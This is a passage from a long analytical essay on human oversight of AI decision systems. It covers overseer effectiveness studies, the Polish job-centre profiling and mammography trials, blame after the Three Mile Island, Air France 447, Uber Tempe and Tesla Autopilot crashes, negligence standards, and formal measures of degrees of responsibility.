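Scantamburlo, Crafa and Grandi, in *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, want the people who oversee AI to practise civic virtues together, and propose three exercises. In the first, a small group of colleagues discusses which values they share. In the second, they take a decision in a particular case and ask whether they would want it as a rule for everyone. In the third, they discuss a case in which following the rule might do harm.

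Caseworkers might start with the rule "confirm every flag unless the file clearly contradicts it", and then consider how it applies to a claimant whose payslips arrived late. But discussion can also lead a group to adopt a bad rule. Scantamburlo and colleagues imagine doctors deciding to tell patients that a diagnosis came from AI only if the doctor fully agrees with it. A patient might most want to know about the AI when the doctor has doubts.

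The exercises have been tried in social services and criminal justice, but Scantamburlo and colleagues have not yet assessed their use in overseeing AI. They say the exercises are not meant to make up for the limits of human attention and judgement. A ministry would also have to give caseworkers time away from their targets to do the exercises.

### If everyone is responsible

Hannah Arendt, writing about postwar Germany, warned that where everyone is guilty, nobody is. When innocent Germans declared that they were all guilty, they gave cover to the people who had committed the crimes. A minister could do something similar by announcing that "we all share responsibility" for a culture of suspicion towards claimants.

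Arendt objected to collective guilt, but she accepted that people can have political responsibility as members of a community, and Young developed her own view partly from this. Young and Buddeberg can answer the objection because they keep individual liability. The claimant can agree with the minister about the culture and still ask who approved the target. Mühlhoff is more vulnerable to the objection because he describes users' collective behaviour as "ethically blameworthy", even though he says that collective responsibility is not about past blame.

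Even with this reply, each person can still leave a shared duty to someone else, a more practical worry that also applies to Floridi's rule. Young's four grounds narrow down who should act, and Apel would have people assign the task to somebody. Assigning it works if an organisation such as the union takes on something definite, like timing a sample of reviews by March, but it works much less well for voters who have never met.

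Martha Nussbaum raised another objection in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after Young's death. Suppose the union learns in January that its members are missing obvious errors, and by December it has done nothing. Young would say it still has a duty to act. Nussbaum thinks people should also be able to say it is now at fault, because otherwise the duty always lies in the future and nobody ever fails to meet it.

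Young allowed people to criticise those who do too little, but she wanted to avoid blame because it makes people defensive and harder to organise. This is a reason to be careful about expressing blame, but it doesn't show that nobody deserves it. Nussbaum is right about the union, which had the evidence and the means to act. She is less clearly right about an ordinary voter, who had to choose whether to spend the year campaigning about benefits, prisons or the climate. Buddeberg's view that responsible people owe others reasons helps here, because members could ask the union's officers to explain themselves before deciding whether to blame them.

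The claimant's simpler complaint is that a duty to change the system next year doesn't help her pay this month's rent. That is correct, and Young never meant shared responsibility to replace compensation. The claimant still has to get her money from the ministry, by appealing or going to court, but whether she can may depend on what other people have organised. The Australian government conceded one of the Robodebt test cases in November 2019, and six months later it announced refunds, most of them for people who had never been to court.

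## Whether one person can oversee an AI system, and whether a group does better

People received their Robodebt refunds years after the debt notices. A human overseer is meant to catch such mistakes before anyone loses money. Researchers have watched recruiters, bankers, radiologists and job-centre clerks at work to study whether one person can do this. They have less evidence on whether several people do it better.

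### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight by its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. The EDPS borrowed its four conditions from their work, in which an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all of them:

- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option".
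- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough to notice a risk and to see which action would reduce it. She need not know everything about the system.
- **Self-control.** She can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who has not slept may be unable to, and so may someone whose job is so dull that her mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. A racist who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly may meet the first three conditions, but he fails this one.

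Sterz and colleagues hold that meeting the first three conditions also makes someone morally responsible. The racist is therefore responsible for what he does but ineffective as an overseer. A caseworker who could not have known that a flag was wrong is also ineffective, but he is not responsible for the mistake.

All four conditions describe a person, yet an employer can supply or remove much of what they require. The factors that Sterz and colleagues list divide roughly like this:

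| Condition | What the overseer brings | What the supplier or employer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Expertise in the subject | Controls that work, and time to use them |
| Epistemic access | Expertise and conscientiousness | A readable display, training, and time to study the case |
| Self-control | Conscientiousness and motivation | A job that is neither exhausting nor too dull |
| Fitting intentions | Conscientiousness and motivation | Targets that don't conflict with the task |

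Fear of a manager is harder to classify. The EDPS treats it as a lack of agency, but Sterz and colleagues' concept of self-control is narrower than agency. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and a frightened caseworker still has the real option of rejecting a flag. The fear is more likely to affect his intentions, since he may start trying to avoid trouble rather than mistakes.

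### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Most of them work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

They began with 528 people in Italy and Germany, who acted as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also each received a loan of 100 units, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at these tasks. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

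Finally, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third the generic one. The researchers told them which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

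The professionals largely ignored the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a longer report on the same experiment, compare the professionals' choices with the AI's recommendations. The figures are average repayments for bankers and average correct sums for recruiters:

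| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109 | 110 | 107 |
| Applicants the AI recommended to bankers | – | 120 | 115 |
| Applicants the recruiters chose | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Applicants the AI recommended to recruiters | – | 65 | 61 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and having the AI did not improve their results. They would have done better by always following it. The table probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people and did not test them on a separate group. Its advantage over the professionals might shrink with new applicants.

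Professionals often ignored the AI's advice, but this did not protect them from its bias. The generic AI made them less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the bias against Italians among German professionals. The 2025 report is inconsistent on gender. Its summary says the generic AI introduced a bias against women, but its detailed analysis says the AI reduced an existing bias against men, which reversed into a bias against women among male professionals.

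Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals also judged their own behaviour poorly. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and those given the fair version did not rate it as fairer. This is a problem for the part of Article 14 that asks overseers to remain aware of automation bias, because people may misjudge how much a machine influences them.

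The experiment is a weaker test of oversight than it looks. The researchers paid the professionals for picking applicants who performed well and did not ask them to prevent discrimination. Sterz and colleagues describe almost exactly this conflict of roles, in which a manager has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the system that ranks them. Someone whose only job was to look for unfair recommendations might have done better. The task was also unusual, since recruiters rarely have to guess how fast people can add from their age and income.

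The finding that professionals put their company's interests first comes from interviews with 13 volunteers, not from the experiment. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen people are too few to show how common this attitude is, but it is plausible for employees. If it is common, a company that wants its overseers to resist unfair recommendations will have to tell them to. The volunteers asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

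In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre calls for a shift from individual oversight to an "integrated system", with training, clear guidelines and continuous monitoring of results. This may well be the right remedy, but the experiment is evidence only of a problem with individual oversight, because no group in it worked under such a system.

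Participants in an American experiment followed the AI more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how University of Washington researchers asked people to pick three of five candidates for an interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and memberships indicated their race. Participants chose first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, and their choices reflected the bias. Perhaps they followed the AI more closely because equal qualifications gave them little reason to prefer anyone else. In both experiments, the AI's bias affected the result even though people made the choices.

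### Polish clerks who rarely said no

Clerks in Polish job centres had to answer to managers, unlike participants in an experiment. From 2014 to 2019 they used a computerised questionnaire that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. The answers came from fixed lists, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

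Someone with a wrong profile could miss out on a training course or a subsidised job. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut large numbers of people out of such programmes and denied them a right of appeal. The clerk was therefore an important safeguard, and the software let him reject the computer's result.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The labour ministry wanted staff to have the final say, but it also wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standardised way.

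An override rate of 1% doesn't show how many errors the clerks missed, because it would be about right if the computer had been correct 99% of the time. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics, and found that clerks were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it, partly because of policy and organisational factors. Some clerks also worked around the system without openly correcting it. A clerk might, for example, choose a different answer from the list so that the computer produced the profile he thought was right.

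Such a workaround may help the person at the desk, but it hides the fault from the ministry, which sees that its staff almost never correct the algorithm and concludes that it works. The override rate can therefore understate both how much clerks intervene and how often the algorithm is wrong.

*How Context Matters*, a later article on the same scheme, notes that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on machines. It identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that shaped the clerks' oversight. A clerk can work on his own professionalism but has little influence over the other factors. The Polish case is therefore strong evidence that a badly supported overseer fails, but it can't show how the same clerks would have done with more time and a promise that nobody would punish them for overriding the system. The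 scheme ended after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled, on procedural grounds, that it violated data protection standards.

### One radiologist or two

Radiologists have far more training for their task than the Polish clerks had for theirs, but an AI's mistakes can still mislead them. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The experiment was small and is now old, and it does not show whether radiologists with a good system find more cancers overall.

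The Swedish MASAI trial addressed that question by randomly assigning more than 105,000 women to two kinds of mammogram screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group, against 5.0 in the other group, with radiologists doing about 44% fewer readings.

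This is good evidence that one person can oversee an AI system, since for most women one radiologist with AI replaced two without it. But the trial measured how many cancers were found, not how often radiologists corrected the AI, and two radiologists still read the highest-risk cases.

The ministry could concentrate human attention in the same way. If the caseworker read only the 20 most doubtful files a day, he would have 24 minutes for each. Someone would still have to check a sample of the rest, because a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

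### When a second checker helps

Suppose the model wrongly flags 1,000 honest claimants, and a caseworker misses 20% of these errors, so 200 people lose their payments. The ministry then adds an equally good second caseworker and stops payments only if both confirm the flag. If the caseworkers' mistakes are independent, the second misses 20% of the 200, so 40 people lose their payments, or 4% of those wrongly flagged.

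"Independent" means that an error the first caseworker misses is no harder than any other for the second to catch. If both defer to the same score, the second will confirm nearly all of the same 200 flags. The general rule is:

share both miss = share the first misses × chance that the second misses those same errors

If that chance is 50%, the pair misses 10% of the errors. If it is 95%, the pair misses 19%, so the second person catches very few of the errors the first one missed.

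Two caseworkers can also miss the same errors without deferring to anything. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 errors are invisible in the file because a payslip is missing. Each caseworker misses those 100 and another 100 of the remaining 900. Even if they work independently on the visible errors, both will miss about 111 of the 1,000, or 11%. A third reader of the same file could not reduce that below 10%, but telephoning the claimant might.

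The voting rule matters too. If the ministry dropped a flag only when both caseworkers rejected it, an error would survive whenever either of them missed it. As a pair, independent caseworkers would then miss 36% of errors, more than one would miss alone. Letting either of them reject a flag protects honest claimants better but also lets more real fraud through.

With the same staff, having two caseworkers read each file would cut the time for each reading from six minutes to three. The pair would catch more errors than one caseworker with six minutes only if their mistakes were independent and each missed fewer than about 45% of errors, since 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.20, the single caseworker's miss rate.

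The AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match separately. This helps, but both start from a match the machine produced. Sterz and colleagues discuss letting overseers form their own view before they see the AI's output. The ministry could go further by hiding the first caseworker's answer from the second and mixing unflagged files with flagged ones, so that neither could guess whether the model had flagged a file.

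### Groups that decide together

People who discuss a case give up some of this independence, but they may notice things that none of them would have noticed alone. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who used AI to judge whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, whereas an overseer should rely on it selectively.

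The groups did better in other ways. They were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation, and their accuracy was more even across groups of defendants. That confidence could matter in a job centre, where a clerk who doubts the computer may want a colleague to agree before saying so. But the result suggests that discussion alone does not stop people from deferring to a machine.

People affected by a decision may also care who made it. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) examines how the make-up of the decision-makers affects whether those people see a decision as fair. Perceived fairness is separate from accuracy, since a claimant could find a panel fairer than a lone caseworker even if the panel missed as many errors.

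### A test the ministry could run

Green concluded from earlier research that most people cannot do what oversight policies require. The newer evidence is more mixed, partly because the overseers worked under different conditions. A fair comparison of one overseer with two would hold total staff time constant. The ministry could take old files in which investigators had established the truth and assign each file to one caseworker for twelve minutes, to two working separately for six minutes each, or to two discussing it together for six minutes. It would count the wrong flags they confirmed and the correct flags they rejected, and compare both with the model's results alone.

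If the lone caseworker did as well as either pair and clearly better than the model, that would support oversight by one person, and the ministry should change its six-minute limit. If the pair who worked separately did best, the ministry should hire second checkers, but the result would support using several individuals rather than a group. The strongest support for group oversight would come if the pair who talked did best, especially if they caught errors that neither member had noticed beforehand. If nobody did better than the model, the ministry should spend the money on improving it.

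## Who is blamed when an overseen system does harm

Even if the ministry's test showed that nobody can catch the model's mistakes in six minutes, people might go on blaming the caseworker who confirmed them. A claimant, a journalist or a disciplinary panel can find him much more easily than the engineer who chose the training data.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it can take the blame, leaving the technology's reputation intact. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the operator's expense, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

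Elish writes mainly about public perceptions of fault, not court judgments. Calling an operator a moral crumple zone implies that some of the blame belongs elsewhere. An operator who could easily have prevented an accident but didn't bother is simply at fault. To use the term fairly, we first have to work out what the operator could see and do.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started. Then a relief valve opened and jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Valves that workers had left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup supply, and nothing in the control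 room showed this.

The operators had no direct display of the water level in the steam generators. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded there was too much water. They switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

A presidential commission found systemic problems behind the Three Mile Island accident and recommended better control-room design. It also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, months before the commission reported, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A later Associated Press story mentioned the badly designed control room only at the end.

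"Human failures" could include those of managers, who kept the reactor running even though they had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble. But Elish observes that people who talk about human error after an accident generally mean the operator's error, not the designer's.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft themselves. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and these pilots had enough height and time to do it.

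The design of the cockpit made their mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted, so the right action seemed to cause the problem.

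French investigators concluded that the frozen sensors had started the chain of events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. They also named poor training and the aircraft's feedback to the pilots as causes. Headlines in American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN's story did not mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

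Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots encourages people to blame the pilot. Under American rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does so and the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. Nobody certifies how well the pilot and the autopilot work together.

A few headlines are too little evidence of how often operators are blamed unfairly, and Elish herself gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients, a New York Times headline blamed a "computer mistake", although a technician had typed the commands. By then, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly where an accident becomes public at once. The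 benefits errors would come to light slowly, through appeals, so the caseworker may be more at risk of blame from his manager than from newspapers.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash, is harder to describe as a moral crumple zone because she did something plainly wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked up about a second before the car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash.

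The Board also found a long list of failures at Uber:

- The software could not anticipate that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally met such people.
- Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been before.
- Engineers had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash, to avoid possible radar interference.
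- About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The Board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that did not put safety first (*U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, Insurance Journal, 2019).

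The NTSB determines "probable cause" to prevent future crashes, not to assign blame, though the term is easy to misread as a verdict of guilt. American law forbids using the NTSB's reports as evidence in civil actions for damages. All six of its recommendations were to organisations and public authorities.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the criminal case to Sheila Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. She wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons and mentioned no manager or engineer. The Board did not adopt its final report on Uber's safety culture until that November.

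Polk returned the case to the local office, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports the arguments in court. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer said a crash was only a matter of time without a second employee in the car. The defence also disputed what she had been looking at, saying it was work messages on another phone.

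The prosecutor and the defence lawyer could both have been right. If the NTSB's account is correct, Vasquez chose to play a video, which is worse than letting her mind wander. But the NTSB also describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation, and says people are "very poor" at watching automated systems for failures. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put a second operator back in each car, left the factory-fitted braking on and installed cameras that alert inattentive drivers. The company evidently could have taken much more care before the crash.

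Uber faced some consequences, since it settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). But a settlement need not explain who removed the second operator or what that person knew about the risk. No one at Uber was asked those questions in the criminal case, and that was more unfair to Vasquez than the conviction itself.

### A jury that blamed both

Jurors in a Florida case could hold both the driver and the carmaker responsible. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, turned on. He dropped his phone and was looking for it on the floor when the car ran a stop sign at about 65 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

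McGee had settled with Angulo and Benavides's family before the trial, so he was not a defendant in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Under comparative fault rules, the jury could still assign him a share of the fault. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury assigned 67% to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive.

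The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) puts the compensatory damages at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. If these sums are Tesla's 33% share of the losses, the jury valued the losses at about $129 million in total:

| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fault | 67% | 33% |
| Corresponding share of the losses | About $86 million | $42.6 million |
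| Punitive damages | None, as he was not a defendant | $200 million |

Florida law generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so Angulo and the estate could not collect McGee's $86 million from Tesla. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a victim could claim the full loss from the manufacturer. Tesla bore a third of the fault but came to owe $242.6 million because the total also included punitive damages for its own conduct.

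Marquette University Law School explains that in most American states, a driver with McGee's share of the fault could not have recovered anything from Tesla if he had been the one injured. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, so verdicts like this one may be rare.

Tesla said McGee deserved all the blame. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which several business groups filed in support of Tesla, makes this argument in more detail. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and the groups say no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs wanted automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, but a car with that feature might brake for obstacles that aren't there and be hit from behind. The groups also warn that manufacturers will leave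 out new safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added more.

The point about braking is good because a precaution that causes other crashes may not be worth taking. It applies less well to the complaint about where Autopilot could be used, since Tesla could have limited Autopilot to suitable roads without making any car brake suddenly. The groups also rely on industry custom, but a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it.

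In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending, with its last entry in July 2026.

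Apportioning fault is an established legal way to hold several parties responsible for one harm, whatever the appeal court decides. The jury could treat McGee as reckless and still find that Tesla had sold a defective car. Criminal courts have no equivalent, because they convict or acquit each defendant separately. Prosecutors could have charged both Vasquez and Uber, but the court could not have assigned each a percentage of the guilt.

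### When an overseer is negligent

An injured person who sues an overseer or an employer will usually have to prove negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes define reasonable care with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

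Suppose a second six-minute reading of each file would cost the ministry €4 in wages. Without it, one file in 100 ends with an honest claimant losing €3,000, and the second reading would prevent half of these mistakes. It would therefore save an average of 0.005 × €3,000 = €15 per file. This is more than the €4 it costs, so the ministry is negligent if it does without the second reading. But the caseworker can't hire a colleague. If he reads every file twice himself, he will finish 40 cases a day instead of 80 and may lose his job. If a court counts that as part of his burden, he is not negligent under the same formula, although the ministry is.

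In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin doubts that the negligence formula works for overseers of advanced AI. If a hospital buys a system because it detects tumours that no doctor can see, a doctor cannot check its results by looking harder, so the burden of checking is effectively infinite. Htin also argues that when regulators require a task people cannot reliably perform, operating the system at all may become a breach of duty.

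But negligence law requires reasonable care, not success. If no amount of looking would have revealed the error, then under the formula the doctor was clearly not negligent in missing it. It is harder to say whether the hospital was negligent in relying on her as a safeguard.

What counts as reasonable also depends partly on how people normally behave. Htin cites a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, in which every participant followed a robot instead of taking a clearly marked exit, even though the robot had already malfunctioned. An overseer's lawyer could use this to argue that trusting a machine is ordinary human behaviour. A judge might reply that ordinary behaviour is not always reasonable, especially from someone whose job is to question the machine.

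Htin proposes more specific duties for the organisations involved:

- The deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the job for human attention. A court might, for example, have judges write down their reasoning before they see a defendant's risk score.
- The deployer would also have to train staff to recognise how the system fails, as well as how it normally works.
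- When nobody could explain a harm, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard.
- Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system in use and report serious failures.

The presumption would help people like the benefits claimant, who cannot inspect the model. But a developer with complete paperwork might escape blame even if the system was dangerous.

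Overseers need a clear standard too. Htin describes critics accusing social workers of ignoring the data if they overrule a prediction and a tragedy follows, and of enforcing bias if they act on a biased prediction. A ministry that wrote down when social workers should override the model could judge them by how they decided instead of by how the case turned out.

### How people assign blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control of it. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. If a human and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient about faulty automation.

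The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned most of the fault to the driver, but it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. One verdict cannot refute an experiment, but the jurors heard detailed evidence about Tesla's design choices that people reading a short story about a crash do not get. This may have made the jurors readier to blame the manufacturer.

Overseers also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI blocked those it classed as unsafe. Participants could select six, four, two or one, depending on their group. In the tenth flight every action led to a crash, so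 that everyone experienced at least one crash.

Afterwards, participants rated their own moral responsibility on a seven-point scale. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and ratings did not differ significantly between those with two, four or six. The one-action group also made better decisions in the first nine flights, because the AI always left the correct action available.

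The people who had more than one action available felt responsible even though no choice in the last flight would have saved the drone. They probably didn't know this, and their ratings may also reflect earlier crashes. But the result suggests that having a choice makes people feel responsible, whether or not the choice could have helped. An employer could exploit this by adding a second button that achieves nothing, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

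Participants who had a choice spread responsibility across themselves, the AI and its developer. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the study's summary, ratings of the AI did not change either, but the detailed results show a difference between participants with one available action and those with six. Participants held the AI about as responsible as its developer, which conflicts with most philosophical theories, because they hold that a computer system cannot be a moral agent.

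This is evidence about how people think, not about who deserves blame. Most participants could be wrong about the AI, just as a jury can be wrong about a driver. The study also asked people about their own responsibility, not a stranger's, and did not ask about the overseer's employer. The caseworker, who can choose between "confirm" and "reject", would probably feel responsible for a wrong flag even if he could not have detected the error from the file. His guilt would reflect well on him, but it wouldn't show that he was at fault.

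### Misplaced blame or a mistaken theory

Individualists can agree with almost everything Elish says. She calls the blame misattributed because the operators had limited control, and individualists already treat control as a condition of blame. She wants investigators to look at interface designers, plant managers and regulators, whom individualists can also hold responsible. On this view, moral crumple zones result from a poor application of individualism and can be remedied without abandoning it.

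This reply succeeds as a defence of the theory, because neither Three Mile Island nor the Tempe crash requires us to believe that a company has guilt beyond that of the people in it.

This argument gives less support to the common practice of looking for one person in control. In accident after accident, operators attract blame because they are at the scene, they act last, and rules often name them as responsible. Within days of the Tempe crash, a newspaper quoted the local police chief as saying that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The safety board took 20 months to document what Uber's managers had done. An investigator who needs only one culprit will usually find the operator first and can stop there. Thompson's approach of examining everyone who contributed would avoid this, but it takes time and the power to demand documents.

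A more persistent investigator could have found individuals to question at Uber. The NTSB found that the head of operations was also the safety manager and had no experience in safety management. That person and whoever gave them the second job are both candidates for blame, and an individualist would want to know what each of them knew.

The Florida jury held Tesla responsible without settling which of its engineers or managers had been careless. This helped the victims, who might never have been able to prove who was at fault. An individualist can explain the compensatory damages as a way of deciding who should pay. The punitive damages are harder to explain this way because they punish the company, and Tesla disputed whether it had shown "reckless disregard for human life". An individualist has to either identify the reckless people at Tesla or treat the phrase as shorthand, while someone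 who believes in group agents can take it literally. The group view therefore fits the verdict more naturally, although a court can treat a company as an agent for convenience even if it isn't one.

People who look for moral crumple zones may also excuse operators too easily. One way to check is to imagine a reasonably careful person in the operator's place. At Three Mile Island, that person would have seen the same misleading reading and might well have switched off the same pumps. In Key Largo, a careful driver would have left the phone on the floor until he could stop. In Tempe, a driver who had put her phone away would probably have seen Herzberg in time, though it is less certain that anyone could stay alert through night after night of uneventful test drives.

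Whether the caseworker is to blame depends on what was in the file. If the payslip that cleared the claimant was missing, a careful colleague would also have confirmed the flag, and the caseworker is not to blame. If it was on the first page, he should have seen it even in six minutes. The manager who set the target could still be partly to blame, and a jury dividing the fault between them would have to decide each one's percentage.

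## Whether responsibility for a joint decision can be divided among its makers

When a jury divides the fault for the claimant's loss between the caseworker and his manager, the percentages have to add up to 100. Individualists might like moral responsibility to work the same way. If every part of it belonged to some person, none would be left for the ministry, or for a unit made up of a caseworker and a model. Computer scientists and engineers have tried to calculate each party's responsibility exactly, but a few researchers claim to have proved that this is impossible for some systems.

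### How close each person came to being decisive

In an election won by 11 votes to 0, no single voter made a difference, because the winner would have won without any one of them. It would be odd to conclude that nobody was responsible for the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this conclusion by counting how far each voter was from being decisive. A person's degree of responsibility is

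1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made that person's act decisive. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters was already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five losing voters have 0.

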